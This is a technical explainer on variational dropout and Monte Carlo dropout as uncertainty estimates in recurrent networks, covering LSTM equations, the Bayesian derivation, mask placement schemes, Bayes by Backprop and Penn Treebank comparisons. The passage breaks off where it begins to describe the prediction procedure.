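# Variational dropout as an uncertainty estimate in recurrent neural networks

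## Recurrent networks, dropout and the uncertainty of a prediction

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and passes a summary of what it has processed so far, called the hidden state, to the next step. Engineers use such networks to forecast river flow, water quality and other quantities that sensors record over time. The usual network gives one forecast and no indication of how far to trust it. Dropout is an easy way to add one. The user runs the trained network many times on the same sequence, each time with a different random selection of its units switched off, and takes the disagreement between the outputs as the model's uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, derived a form of this procedure, called variational dropout, from variational inference, which approximates a probability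 distribution too complicated to compute with a simpler one.

*Multivariate LSTM Modeling for Wastewater Quality Prediction* (2026) describes a model that forecasts 24 hours ahead at the Seine aval plant in France. Once tuned, the model can be used for new periods without refitting, provided that the general structure of the data stays the same, but the plant's operator has no guarantee that it will. A probe may start to drift, or a factory upstream may discharge something unlike anything in the training records. The network will still produce a plausible curve for tomorrow, since its equations accept any numbers, and the operator has to decide whether to act on it. An uncertainty estimate would help in two different ways if it rose on such days and reflected the likely size of the forecast error on all other days.

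### The recurrent network

The simplest recurrent network updates its hidden state with one equation:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector of inputs at step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state, $W$ and $U$ are matrices of learned weights, and $b$ is a learned offset. The network uses the same $W$, $U$ and $b$ at every step. The entries of $U$ are the recurrent connections, and information from earlier steps reaches the current step only through them. After the last step $T$, a read-out layer turns $h_T$ into a forecast.

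This design has trouble with long memories. During training, the error signal has to travel back through $U$ once for every step, and over a long sequence it tends to shrink to nothing. The LSTM (long short-term memory) network eases the problem with a second stored vector, the cell state $c_t$, and a set of gates that control it:

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i), \qquad f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

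$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o), \qquad g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$

$$c_t = f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(c_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps each value to between 0 and 1, and $\circ$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell to keep, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $g_t$ to add, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell to pass to the hidden state. When $f_t$ is near 1 and $i_t$ is near 0, the cell can hold a value almost unchanged for hundreds of steps. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, works similarly but has two gates and no separate cell.

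Transformers have replaced recurrent networks in most work on text, but forecasters still use recurrent networks. Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026) describe the LSTM behind Google's public river forecasts in *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*. *AIFL* (2026) introduces a streamflow LSTM that ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, trained on more than 18,000 river basins. There are also newer recurrent designs, such as xLSTM, and Maier (2026) notes in *Recording available* that the time-series model TiRex is based on it. TiRex, with 30 million parameters, has a forecasting error of 0.716 in the benchmark table of *Reverso* (2026), close to the 0.705 of TimesFM-2.5, which has 200 million parameters.

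### Dropout, and why it stayed off the recurrent connections

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 as a remedy for overfitting, the tendency of a large network to memorise its training data. Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019), in *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the output of a layer during training as

$$y = f(Wx) \circ m, \qquad m_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1-p)$$

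where $f$ is the layer's activation function. The vector $m$ is the mask, a random pattern of zeros and ones, and the dropout rate $p$ is the probability that a given unit drops out. Since any unit may vanish on any pass, no unit can come to depend on one particular partner. At prediction time the standard practice is to keep every unit and multiply the outputs by $1-p$, so that their average size matches what later layers saw in training. The trained network is then deterministic. Monte Carlo dropout, or MC dropout, leaves the random masks on at prediction time and collects the outputs of many passes.

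This method was hard to apply to recurrent connections. If a single unit of the hidden state holds a fact from early in the sequence, and a new mask is applied to the hidden state at every step, the fact survives $T$ steps with probability $(1-p)^T$. Even at a low rate of $p = 0.1$, that is about 2.5 percent after 35 steps. Several early groups met the problem in practice, and Gal and Ghahramani review their explanations. One group blamed instability in the model, another blamed a drastic change in the network's dynamics, and a group working on handwriting recognition concluded that the noise disrupted sequence modelling.

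Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014), in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, applied dropout only to the connections that run upward from one layer to the next and not to the connections through time, a compromise that many others adopted. In a network of $L$ layers, information then passes through dropout exactly $L+1$ times before it reaches the output, regardless of the number of time steps in between. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, this reduced test perplexity (roughly, the effective number of equally likely choices for the next word) from 114.5 to 78.4. Part of that gain came from using a larger network. The best network without dropout had only 200 units per layer, because larger ones overfitted, while the best with dropout had 1,500.

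In Gal and Ghahramani's experiments, networks with no dropout on the recurrent weights still overfitted. Omitting dropout there is also a drawback for uncertainty estimation, because repeated passes never vary $U$, the part of the model that carries the memory. Gal and Ghahramani applied dropout to the recurrent connections and avoided the compounding loss by using the same mask throughout the sequence.

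### A network with random weights

Ordinary training ends with a single setting of the weights, which we can write $\omega$. A Bayesian treatment keeps many settings in play and gives each a probability. It starts from a prior $p(\omega)$, which describes what weights are plausible before any data arrive; a common choice is an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for each weight. The training data $D$, made up of input sequences $X$ and their targets $Y$, then turn the prior into a posterior by Bayes' rule:

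$$p(\omega \mid D) = \frac{p(Y \mid X, \omega)\, p(\omega)}{p(Y \mid X)}$$

For a new sequence $x^*$, the predictive distribution averages the forecasts of all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid D)\, d\omega$$

Two weight settings that fit the training sequences equally well may give different forecasts for $x^*$, and this difference widens the averaged predictive distribution. The average is hard to compute because the integral runs over every weight in the network. Each LSTM layer in Google's flood model has 512 units, so its four recurrent matrices alone hold more than a million weights. In practice, one draws a few dozen weight settings from a tractable approximation to the posterior and averages their outputs. Each dropout mask amounts to one such draw. The quality of the uncertainty estimate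 depends on how well the approximation matches the posterior in the respects that matter for the task.

### Two sources of uncertainty, and the unfamiliar input

Two kinds of uncertainty can widen a predictive distribution. In *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) attribute aleatoric uncertainty to randomness in the process that generates the data, and epistemic uncertainty to the learner's lack of knowledge about the right model. More data of the same kind would reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

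In *Variational LSTM with Augmented Inputs*, Sapkota, Li and Li (2026) use an LSTM to predict how a structure moves in an earthquake or a storm. Variation in ground motions and in the structure's properties creates aleatoric uncertainty. Training on a limited number of simulations adds epistemic uncertainty, which they estimate with MC dropout. Google's flood model represents noise without random weights by outputting the parameters of a probability distribution for streamflow at each step. That distribution describes the scatter of outcomes under one fixed setting of the weights and doesn't include uncertainty about the weights themselves.

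The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is hard to apply because researchers have used the same name for different quantities. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) documents several of these, including definitions of epistemic uncertainty based on density, information and variance. It argues that people usually mean the reduction in predictive uncertainty that unlimited new data would bring, which can only be estimated from a finite dataset, sometimes poorly. It also calls misleading a often-repeated claim by Kendall and Gal (2017) that epistemic uncertainty grows on inputs far from the training data while aleatoric uncertainty does not. The criticism seems right for neural networks, because a network's noise estimate is a learned function and, like its forecast, is an extrapolation on such inputs, so it can rise or fall.

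Measurements suggest that the two figures are hard to separate in practice as well. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, split the uncertainty of image classifiers into the two parts for twelve methods, including MC dropout. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the rank correlation between the parts was at least 0.78 for every method. Some of this correlation is real, because ambiguous images are also rare in the training set, but they estimated that this accounts for a correlation of 0.45 at most.

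An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, input is one unlike those the model was trained on. A sequence can be unfamiliar in its order alone. For example, a range check would not catch a stuck sensor that repeats a normal reading for six hours. Milder mismatches are common. ECMWF first trained its streamflow model on reconstructions of past weather, but in live use the model would receive weather forecasts, which have their own errors and climatology. ECMWF warns that this mismatch can significantly degrade a model, so it retrained the network on archived forecasts.

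In theory, epistemic uncertainty should grow on inputs unlike the training sequences, because weight settings that give the same predictions on those sequences can give different predictions elsewhere. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular approximation to the posterior preserves these differences.

### Three jobs for an uncertainty estimate

People ask at least three different things of an uncertainty figure, and each has its own measures.

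**Honest error bars on ordinary data.** A forecaster who issues 90 percent intervals should find the true value inside them 90 percent of the time. If the interval for case $i$ runs from $l_i$ to $r_i$, the coverage over $N$ test cases is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\,l_i \le y_i \le r_i\,]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency is called calibration. Coverage is an average and can flatter. If four days in five are calm, intervals that catch the truth on 97.5 percent of calm days and only 60 percent of stormy ones still reach 90 percent overall.

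For classifiers the usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by stated confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl\lvert \text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b) \bigr\rvert$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. The negative log-likelihood scores the whole predictive distribution at once:

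$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, D)$$

Lower values are better for both measures. The negative log-likelihood rises sharply when a model is overconfident. Under a normal distribution, an outcome three standard deviations from the mean scores 4.5 units higher than one at the mean. The measure also falls as predictions become more accurate, so a model can improve its score without improving its error bars.

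**Ranking predictions by risk of error.** A plant that can send a tenth of its forecasts to an expert wants to send the worst tenth. Only the order of the uncertainty values matters here. The common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty $u$ than a randomly chosen right one:

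$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_+ N_-}\sum_{i \in +}\sum_{j \in -} \mathbb{1}[\,u(x_i) > u(x_j)\,]$$

with ties counted as one half. The plus group, of size $N_+$, holds the wrong predictions and the minus group, of size $N_-$, the right ones. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. For forecasts of a continuous quantity, the tester has to decide first how large an error counts as wrong.

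**Flagging unfamiliar inputs.** The same formula applies, with unfamiliar inputs as the plus group and ordinary inputs as the minus group. Even a detector with a respectable score can produce mostly false alarms in use, because unfamiliar inputs are rare. For example, if one sequence in a thousand is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 80 percent of unfamiliar sequences and 10 percent of ordinary ones, fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms will be correct.

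An uncertainty estimate can do one of these jobs well and another badly. Multiplying every uncertainty value by ten preserves their order, so both AUROC scores stay the same, but the error bars become absurdly wide. Giving every forecast the same interval, wide enough to cover 90 percent of past errors, makes coverage about right on ordinary data, but the intervals are useless for ranking or flagging because they are all the same width.

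Real methods can likewise do well on one test of uncertainty and poorly on another. In the 2024 tests of Mucsányi and colleagues, temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by one fitted constant, sharply reduced the calibration error but was no better than the unmodified network at ranking mistakes as more uncertain than correct answers. The method that best detected corrupted images, by measuring how far an input lies from the training data inside the network, could not separate right answers from wrong ones on clean images. Its advantage on corrupted images also vanished when the corruption was one level more severe than the level used to tune it. Hofman and colleagues found a similar split in 2026, again on ImageNet. A single ordinary network was highly competitive at choosing which predictions to withhold, but ensembles of separately trained networks clearly beat it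 at detecting images of unfamiliar kinds.

These results all come from image classifiers and may not transfer to recurrent forecasters. Mucsányi and colleagues found that the ranking of methods changed substantially on nine of thirteen tasks even between two image datasets, ImageNet and a smaller one. The case for dropout in recurrent networks therefore needs evidence from tests on sequences.

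## Two ways to place a distribution over recurrent weights

There are two main ways to approximate the posterior over a recurrent network's weights tractably. Gal and Ghahramani use dropout, which applies a random mask to select the weights present in each pass. Fortunato, Blundell and Vinyals (2017), in *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks*, give each weight its own Gaussian distribution and learn its mean and standard deviation. Both methods minimise the same kind of objective, and both derivations require sampling the weights once per sequence. The methods differ in the shape of the distribution and in how much of it the training data can adjust.

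### The variational objective

Variational inference takes a family of simple distributions $q(\omega)$ over the weights and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise:

$$\text{KL}\bigl(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega \mid D)\bigr) = \int q(\omega)\,\log\frac{q(\omega)}{p(\omega \mid D)}\,d\omega$$

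This contains the posterior, which nobody can compute. Bayes' rule gets around the problem. It replaces $\log p(\omega \mid D)$ with $\log p(Y \mid X,\omega) + \log p(\omega) - \log p(Y \mid X)$, and only the last of these three terms is intractable. Since that term doesn't depend on $q$, the search can ignore it and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\int q(\omega)\,\log p(y_i \mid x_i, \omega)\,d\omega \;+\; \text{KL}\bigl(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\bigr)$$

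where $i$ runs over the $N$ training sequences. The first term is small when weights drawn from $q$ predict the training targets well. The second grows as $q$ moves away from the prior, which discourages $q$ from shrinking onto the single setting that fits best.

For each training sequence, Gal and Ghahramani estimate the integral over all the weights by drawing one setting $\hat\omega$ from $q$, running the network with it and computing $\log p(y_i \mid x_i, \hat\omega)$. This estimate is noisy but correct on average, and the noise tends to average out over many small training steps. In the simple recurrent network, a draw consists of $\hat W$, $\hat U$ and $\hat b$, plus the weights of the read-out layer. The network uses the same recurrent matrix at every step, so a single draw supplies it for all $T$ steps.

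### From random weights to dropped units

Dropout follows from a particular choice of $q$, which groups the weights by the unit they leave. Let $u_k$ be the vector of weights that carry hidden unit $k$ to the next step. With the equations as written here, this is column $k$ of $U$. Gal and Ghahramani write their vectors as rows, so they speak of a row of the weight matrix. They give each group an independent mixture of two narrow bell curves, one centred at zero:

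$$q(u_k) = p\,\mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I) + (1-p)\,\mathcal{N}(\mu_k, s^2 I)$$

The user chooses the dropout rate $p$ in advance, the width $s$ is tiny, and training adjusts only $\mu_k$. A draw lands almost exactly on zero with probability $p$ and almost exactly on $\mu_k$ otherwise. Write $z_k = 0$ for the first case and $z_k = 1$ for the second, and let $M$ be the matrix whose columns are the $\mu_k$. Then

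$$\hat U h_{t-1} \approx \sum_k z_k\, h_{t-1,k}\, \mu_k = M\,(z \circ h_{t-1})$$

Deleting all the weights that leave a unit has the same effect as multiplying the unit's output by zero. The random matrix $\hat U$ can therefore be written as an ordinary matrix $M$ and a mask $z$, so standard dropout code can sample from $q$. The same construction works for $W$, where the mask is applied to the inputs, and for the read-out layer.

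The KL term remains. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, derived an approximation for networks without recurrence that carries over directly. For a group of $K$ weights and a standard normal prior, it comes to

$$\text{KL}\bigl(q(u_k)\,\|\,p(u_k)\bigr) \approx \frac{1-p}{2}\,\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2 + \frac{K}{2}\bigl(s^2 - \log s^2 - 1\bigr) + \text{constant}$$

The approximation relies on $K$ being large and $s$ small. The two bell curves then hardly overlap, and the divergence of the mixture is close to the weighted sum of the divergences of its parts. In that paper $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit, so its formula has $p$ where this one has $1-p$. Only the first term depends on $\mu_k$. It penalises the squared size of the weights, which is known as weight decay.

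The second term grows without limit as $s$ goes to zero. Gal and Ghahramani avoid this by setting $s$ to roughly the smallest value a computer can distinguish from zero, which makes the term a large constant. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) later showed that the divergence is undefined for exact spikes, although a limiting version exists and has the same gradients.

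Suppose that the network forecasts a continuous quantity and that the noise around its forecast is normal with variance $1/\tau$. Dividing the whole objective by $\tau N$ then gives, apart from constants and a similar penalty on the offsets,

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert y_i - \hat y_i\rVert^2 + \frac{1-p}{2\tau N}\,\lVert M\rVert^2$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the output under one random mask and $M$ now stands for all the weight matrices together. This is the squared error of a network trained with dropout, plus weight decay, so ordinary training already fits $q$. The formula also shows that the prior counts for less as the dataset grows. In practice, people choose the strength of the weight decay by trying several values on held-out data. Many had set it to zero when they used dropout, but Gal and Ghahramani found that it made a clear difference. In their tests on film reviews, stronger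 weight decay gave lower test error.

### Why the mask stays the same for the whole sequence

Because a draw of $U$ amounts to a draw of a mask, using the same $U$ at every step means using the same mask at every step. With a new mask $z_t$ at each step, step $t$ would use the recurrent matrix $M\,\text{diag}(z_t)$, and a sequence of 35 steps could use 35 different matrices. No single value of $U$ could produce that run. The likelihood $p(y \mid x, \omega)$ in the objective belongs to a model with one recurrent matrix, so the run would be a draw from a different model, one with a separate matrix for every step.

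An older explanation treats dropout as an average over a large collection of thinned networks. Gal and Ghahramani point out that this explanation doesn't determine how often to redraw the mask. Keeping the mask the same over time follows from the Bayesian derivation, but it would be an extra assumption under the older explanation, because one could define the collection either way.

In their published code, the array that holds the recurrent masks has one axis for the gates of an LSTM, one for the sequences in a batch and one for the hidden units, but none for time. Each sequence in the batch therefore has its own masks and keeps them from the first step to the last. The code draws new masks the next time the same sequence comes up.

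### Masks in an LSTM

An LSTM computes three gates and a candidate from the same input and hidden state, and this leaves a choice about the masks. In the version with tied weights, one large matrix acts on the input and the hidden state stacked together:

$$\begin{pmatrix} i_t \\ f_t \\ o_t \\ g_t \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma \\ \sigma \\ \sigma \\ \tanh \end{pmatrix}\left( W \begin{pmatrix} x_t \circ z_x \\ h_{t-1} \circ z_h \end{pmatrix} + b \right)$$

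The code draws $z_x$ and $z_h$ once per sequence, and all four computations lose the same inputs and the same hidden units. The version with untied weights has a separate matrix for each computation and a separate mask for each matrix. The forget gate, for example, becomes

$$f_t = \sigma\bigl(W_f (x_t \circ z_x^f) + U_f (h_{t-1} \circ z_h^f) + b_f\bigr)$$

so it may lose hidden unit 7 while the output gate still receives it. Without dropout the two versions are the same network. With dropout they correspond to different distributions $q$, because tying makes all the recurrent weights that leave a unit vanish together. Untied masks also cost time. In Gal and Ghahramani's implementation, a medium-sized network processed 2,700 words per second with untied weights and 4,700 with tied ones, since four small matrix products took the place of one large one.

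Neither version puts a mask on the cell $c_{t-1}$, which limits the damage that dropout can do to an LSTM's memory.

If each component of $x_t$ is one sensor's reading, the input mask $z_x$ removes some sensors for the whole sequence. Part of the disagreement between passes will therefore reflect how much the forecast depends on individual sensors.

When the inputs are words, the network looks up a vector for each one in an embedding matrix, which has one row per word in the vocabulary. Gal and Ghahramani apply dropout to this matrix too, and a dropped row is missing for the whole sequence. In "the pump feeds the tank", either both occurrences of "the" are dropped or neither is. Only the words in the sequence affect the output, so the program can look up their vectors first and draw masks for those words alone, however large the vocabulary is.

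Dropout on the embeddings changed the effect of recurrent dropout when Gal and Ghahramani trained an LSTM to predict the scores of 5,000 film reviews. With no embedding dropout, a higher dropout rate on the recurrent connections led to more overfitting. With an embedding dropout rate of 0.5, a higher recurrent rate made the network more robust, as expected. They suspect that the many unregularised parameters in the embedding table caused the overfitting. On the same task, a GRU with the full recurrent variational dropout scheme avoided overfitting, but a GRU without any dropout reached a lower test error when training stopped after the second pass through the data.

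### Masks in other places

Several other schemes apply dropout to recurrent networks, and they differ in whether a random pass still corresponds to one draw of the weights.

Zaremba and colleagues apply dropout between layers and draw a new mask at every step. In *Scalable Bayesian Learning of Recurrent Neural Networks for Language Modeling*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2016) describe this as uncertainty on the weights into and out of the hidden layer. Even this description is too strong, because a mask that changes at every step doesn't match any single setting of the input weights. The scheme is a useful regulariser, but its forward passes are not samples from a distribution over the weights of a recurrent network.

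Moon and colleagues, who worked on speech recognition, put the mask on the cell and keep it for the whole sequence:

$$c_t = z_c \circ (f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ g_t)$$

Algebraically, this seems closer to Gal and Ghahramani's approach, which operates on weights, than they claim when they call the two fundamentally different. If $z_{c,k} = 0$, cell $k$ is zero at every step, and so is the hidden unit $h_{t,k} = o_{t,k}\tanh(0)$. Deleting every weight that leaves unit $k$, both to the next step and to the layer above, would give the same output. A random pass with a fixed cell mask therefore matches one draw of the weights from a $q$ that drops a unit's recurrent and upward connections together.

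Cell masks cause trouble because of the usual scaling by $1-p$ at prediction time. Semeniuta, Severyn and Barth (2016), in *Recurrent Dropout without Memory Loss*, showed that this scaling is applied to the cell again at every step, so whatever the cell stored $n$ steps ago is multiplied by about $(1-p)^n$. At $p = 0.5$, about one part in 33,000 remains after 15 steps.

They demonstrated the effect on a synthetic task. Each sequence has 15 or 30 symbols, of which only two matter, and the network has to identify those two and their order at the end. With a fixed cell mask, the network learned the training sequences perfectly but scored 25 percent on new sequences of 15 symbols, which is chance level for four possible answers. With masks on the hidden state, as in Gal and Ghahramani's scheme, it solved the task at both lengths, even when the mask changed at every step. If the explanation is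 right, MC dropout should avoid the failure with fixed cell masks because the masks stay on and the network runs as it did in training, provided that the code doesn't rescale the cell.

Semeniuta and colleagues' own remedy is to put the mask on the candidate update:

$$c_t = f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ (z_g \circ g_t)$$

Dropout can then block new information, but it doesn't erase or rescale what the cell already holds. It is equivalent to sampling weights only if the mask stays fixed for the sequence. A dropped unit has a candidate value of zero, which is what $\tanh$ returns when all the weights and the offset that enter the unit are zero, so a fixed mask again matches one draw of the weights. A mask that changes at every step doesn't match any single setting of them. If the mask is fixed and the cell also starts at zero, a unit with $z_{g,k} = 0$ stays at zero throughout, as it does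 with a fixed cell mask. This fits the synthetic task, where both schemes learned the training sequences perfectly and only the one with repeated scaling failed on new ones.

Semeniuta and colleagues also compared the schemes on the Penn Treebank, using a small LSTM of 256 units that already had dropout between layers and a test perplexity of 89.5. At a rate of 0.25, masks on the update lowered this to 87.0 when they changed at every step and 87.6 when they stayed fixed. Masks on the hidden state gave 88.4 when they changed at every step and 89.7 when fixed. Fixed masks therefore did slightly worse in both cases. The reason to use them anyway is that keeping one mask per sequence makes each pass a sample from a distribution over weights, which isn't necessary for regularisation but is for this kind of uncertainty estimate.

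### Another method with the same name

A different method is also called variational dropout. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, replace the zeros and ones of the mask with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance

$$\alpha = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A mask of zeros and ones, divided by $1-p$, has the same mean and variance as the Gaussian noise when $\alpha = p/(1-p)$. A dropout rate of 0.5 thus corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, and a rate of 0.2 to $\alpha = 0.25$. The Gaussian noise can be viewed as an independent normal distribution for each weight, $q(w) = \mathcal{N}(\mu, \alpha\mu^2)$. To avoid confusion, we call this method Gaussian variational dropout and Gal and Ghahramani's scheme recurrent variational dropout.

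Despite their similar names, Gaussian variational dropout and recurrent variational dropout differ in how they set the amount of noise and in their priors. Gaussian variational dropout can learn the amount of noise during training, with a separate $\alpha$ for each layer, unit or weight. Kingma and colleagues capped $\alpha$ at 1 because training tended to get stuck at very large values. In recurrent variational dropout, the user sets $p$, and it stays fixed. Gaussian variational dropout uses a prior that is uniform on the logarithm of a weight's size, because this is the only prior that makes the KL term independent of $\mu$. Hron and colleagues showed that with this prior there is generally no proper posterior to approximate.

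Kingma and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers without recurrent connections, where much of its appeal was speed. Instead of drawing a random weight matrix for every training example, they draw the noisy sums that the matrix would produce, which cut the time for one pass through the data from 1,635 seconds to 7.4. The shortcut doesn't transfer directly to a recurrent matrix. The sums at different steps are correlated because they all depend on the same random $U$, and drawing them independently at each step would remove this correlation, just as changing the mask would.

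### Bayes by Backprop

The alternative to masks is to learn a normal distribution for every weight. This method, called Bayes by Backprop, already existed for networks without recurrence, and Fortunato and colleagues adapted it to recurrent ones. Each weight $\omega_j$ has a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $s_j$, and both are learned, so training adjusts twice as many numbers as in an ordinary network. One update works as follows:

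1. Draw a vector $\varepsilon$ of independent standard normal numbers and set the weights to $\omega = \mu + s \circ \varepsilon$.
2. Run the network on a batch of sequences, with $\omega$ fixed at every step, and compute the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to $\omega$.
3. Add the gradient of this batch's share of the KL term.
4. Use the result to update $\mu$ and $s$. Since $\omega$ changes by $\varepsilon$ for each unit of change in $s$, the loss gradient for $s$ is the gradient for $\omega$ multiplied by $\varepsilon$.

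If noise on a weight harms the predictions, the first term of the objective reduces that weight's $s_j$. If the noise does not affect the predictions, the KL term pulls the weight's distribution towards the prior.

The recurrent setting raises the question of how to count the KL cost. A weight acts $T$ times in a sequence of length $T$, but it is still one random variable, so the objective penalises it once. Long sequences add a complication. It is too expensive to compute gradients through a whole text, so the usual practice is to cut it into segments and process several in parallel. With $B$ minibatches and $C$ segments, Fortunato and colleagues give each piece an equal share of the cost:

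$$\mathcal{L}_{(b,c)} = -\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(y^{(b,c)} \mid x^{(b,c)}, h_{\text{prev}}, \omega)\bigr] + \frac{1}{BC}\,\text{KL}\bigl(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\bigr)$$

where $h_{\text{prev}}$ is the network's final state from the previous segment. The shares add up to one full KL term per pass through the data. To get a sense of scale, the Penn Treebank has 929,000 training words, and Zaremba and colleagues processed 20 segments of 35 words at a time. A pass then takes about 1,300 updates. Charging the full cost at each of them would make the prior count 1,300 times over.

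Training on segments also departs from the derivation, which requires the weights to stay fixed for the whole sequence. The algorithm draws new weights for every minibatch of segments, so the weights change at each segment boundary while the state computed with the old weights carries over. All sequences in a minibatch also share one draw, whereas the dropout scheme gives each sequence its own mask.

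Fortunato and colleagues give each weight a prior that is a mixture of a wide and a narrow normal distribution, both centred at zero. This is the reverse of the dropout derivation, in which the prior is a single normal distribution and $q$ is the mixture.

**Posterior sharpening.** Random weights make the gradients noisy, and training can be unstable as a result. To reduce the noise, Fortunato and colleagues let the current batch of data shift the weights before the network uses them. They first draw $\varphi$ from the learned normal distribution, compute the gradient $g_\varphi$ of the prediction loss at $\varphi$, and then draw the weights near a point one step downhill:

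$$\omega \sim \mathcal{N}(\varphi - \eta \circ g_\varphi,\; s_0^2 I)$$

The vector $\eta$ holds a learned step size for each weight. A second KL term in the objective penalises the shift by comparing the shifted distribution with a normal distribution of the same width centred at $\varphi$. For two such distributions the term equals $\lVert \eta \circ g_\varphi \rVert^2 / (2 s_0^2)$, so a step improves the objective only if it improves the fit by more than this amount. After one pass through the Penn Treebank, the sharpened model had a perplexity of 227, against 258 without sharpening. It trained at 0.4 times the speed of the original LSTM, while plain Bayes by Backprop trained at 0.7 times.

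The gradient $g_\varphi$ depends on the true outputs $y$ as well as the inputs. An operator forecasting tomorrow's values doesn't have them yet, and so can only draw from the unsharpened distribution.

**How the two distributions differ.** Under dropout, a weight is $\mu$ with probability $1-p$ and zero otherwise, so its mean is $(1-p)\mu$ and its variance is $p(1-p)\mu^2$. The ratio of its mean to its standard deviation is

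$$\frac{(1-p)\,|\mu|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,|\mu|} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

which is the same for every weight with the same dropout rate. At $p = 0.2$ it is always 2. The data can make a weight larger or smaller, but they cannot make it more or less certain relative to its size. Bayes by Backprop doesn't have this restriction, and the ratios it learns carry real information. When Fortunato and colleagues ranked the weights by $|\mu_j|/s_j$ and set the lowest-ranked ones to zero, they could remove about 80 percent of them with little effect on validation perplexity.

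Dropout removes all of a unit's outgoing weights at once, while this version of Bayes by Backprop treats every weight as independent. Neither structure is likely to match the true posterior closely.

Gan and colleagues add random noise to each training update, so that the weights keep moving around the posterior instead of settling at one point. They save copies of the network along the way and average their predictions, which avoids choosing a $q$. The method also applies to the recurrent weights, but the user has to store and run many full networks. Gan and colleagues saved 72 for the Penn Treebank.

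### What the Penn Treebank results measured

Researchers compared these methods on word prediction. The table gives test perplexities, all for an LSTM with two layers of 650 units. The figures date from 2014 to 2017 and are of historical interest. Fortunato and colleagues already cited a perplexity of 70.9 from other architectures.

| Training method | How it predicts | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
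| No dropout, training stopped early | One pass | 121.7 |
| Fixed masks on the cell | One pass | 97.0 |
| Fixed masks on the cell, plus embedding dropout | One pass | 86.5 |
| New masks at every step, between layers only | One pass | 82.7 |
| Recurrent variational dropout, tied weights | One pass | 79.7 |
| Recurrent variational dropout, tied weights | 1,000 random passes | 79.0 |
| Recurrent variational dropout, untied weights | One pass | 79.7 |
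| Recurrent variational dropout, untied weights | 1,000 random passes | 78.6 |
| Bayes by Backprop | One pass with the mean weights | 75.5 |
| Bayes by Backprop with posterior sharpening | Upper bound that uses the true words | 74.8 |

Bayes by Backprop improved on recurrent variational dropout by about four points, while recurrent variational dropout had improved on masks between layers by three. The comparison is not strictly controlled. Gal and Ghahramani kept Zaremba and colleagues' settings and tuned only the dropout rates and the weight decay, while Fortunato and colleagues tuned the prior, the learning rate and its decay, and took the dropout figures from the earlier papers.

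For uncertainty, the second column matters more than the third. The score of 75.5 comes from a single pass with every weight set to its mean, so the prediction doesn't use the learned standard deviations. Fortunato and colleagues also tried averaging over random draws of the weights, but found it was not significantly better than using the means. A model could therefore reach the same perplexity with standard deviations that are far too small or too large.

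Averaging over masks lowered the dropout networks' perplexity slightly, by 0.7 points with tied weights and 1.1 with untied weights. Gal and Ghahramani's larger network, with 1,500 units per layer, improved from 75.2 to 73.4 with untied weights. Averaging ten separately trained large networks, each with random masks, lowered the perplexity to 68.7. Evidently, the separately trained networks differed in useful ways that varying the masks of one network did not capture.

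Gal and Ghahramani chose the dropout rates that gave the lowest validation perplexity, which for the medium network were 0.2 on the embeddings and recurrent connections and 0.35 on the inputs and outputs. Those rates also determine how much the passes disagree, but Gal and Ghahramani did not check during tuning whether the disagreement was the right size. They measured how well the method prevents overfitting and left assessing uncertainty in these LSTMs to future research. Fortunato and colleagues went further and compared their model with a dropout network on text in reverse word order.

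## Turning repeated passes into an uncertainty figure

MC dropout requires no extra training. The user takes a network already trained with dropout and changes only how it runs at prediction time. With recurrent variational dropout, the procedure for one sequence is:

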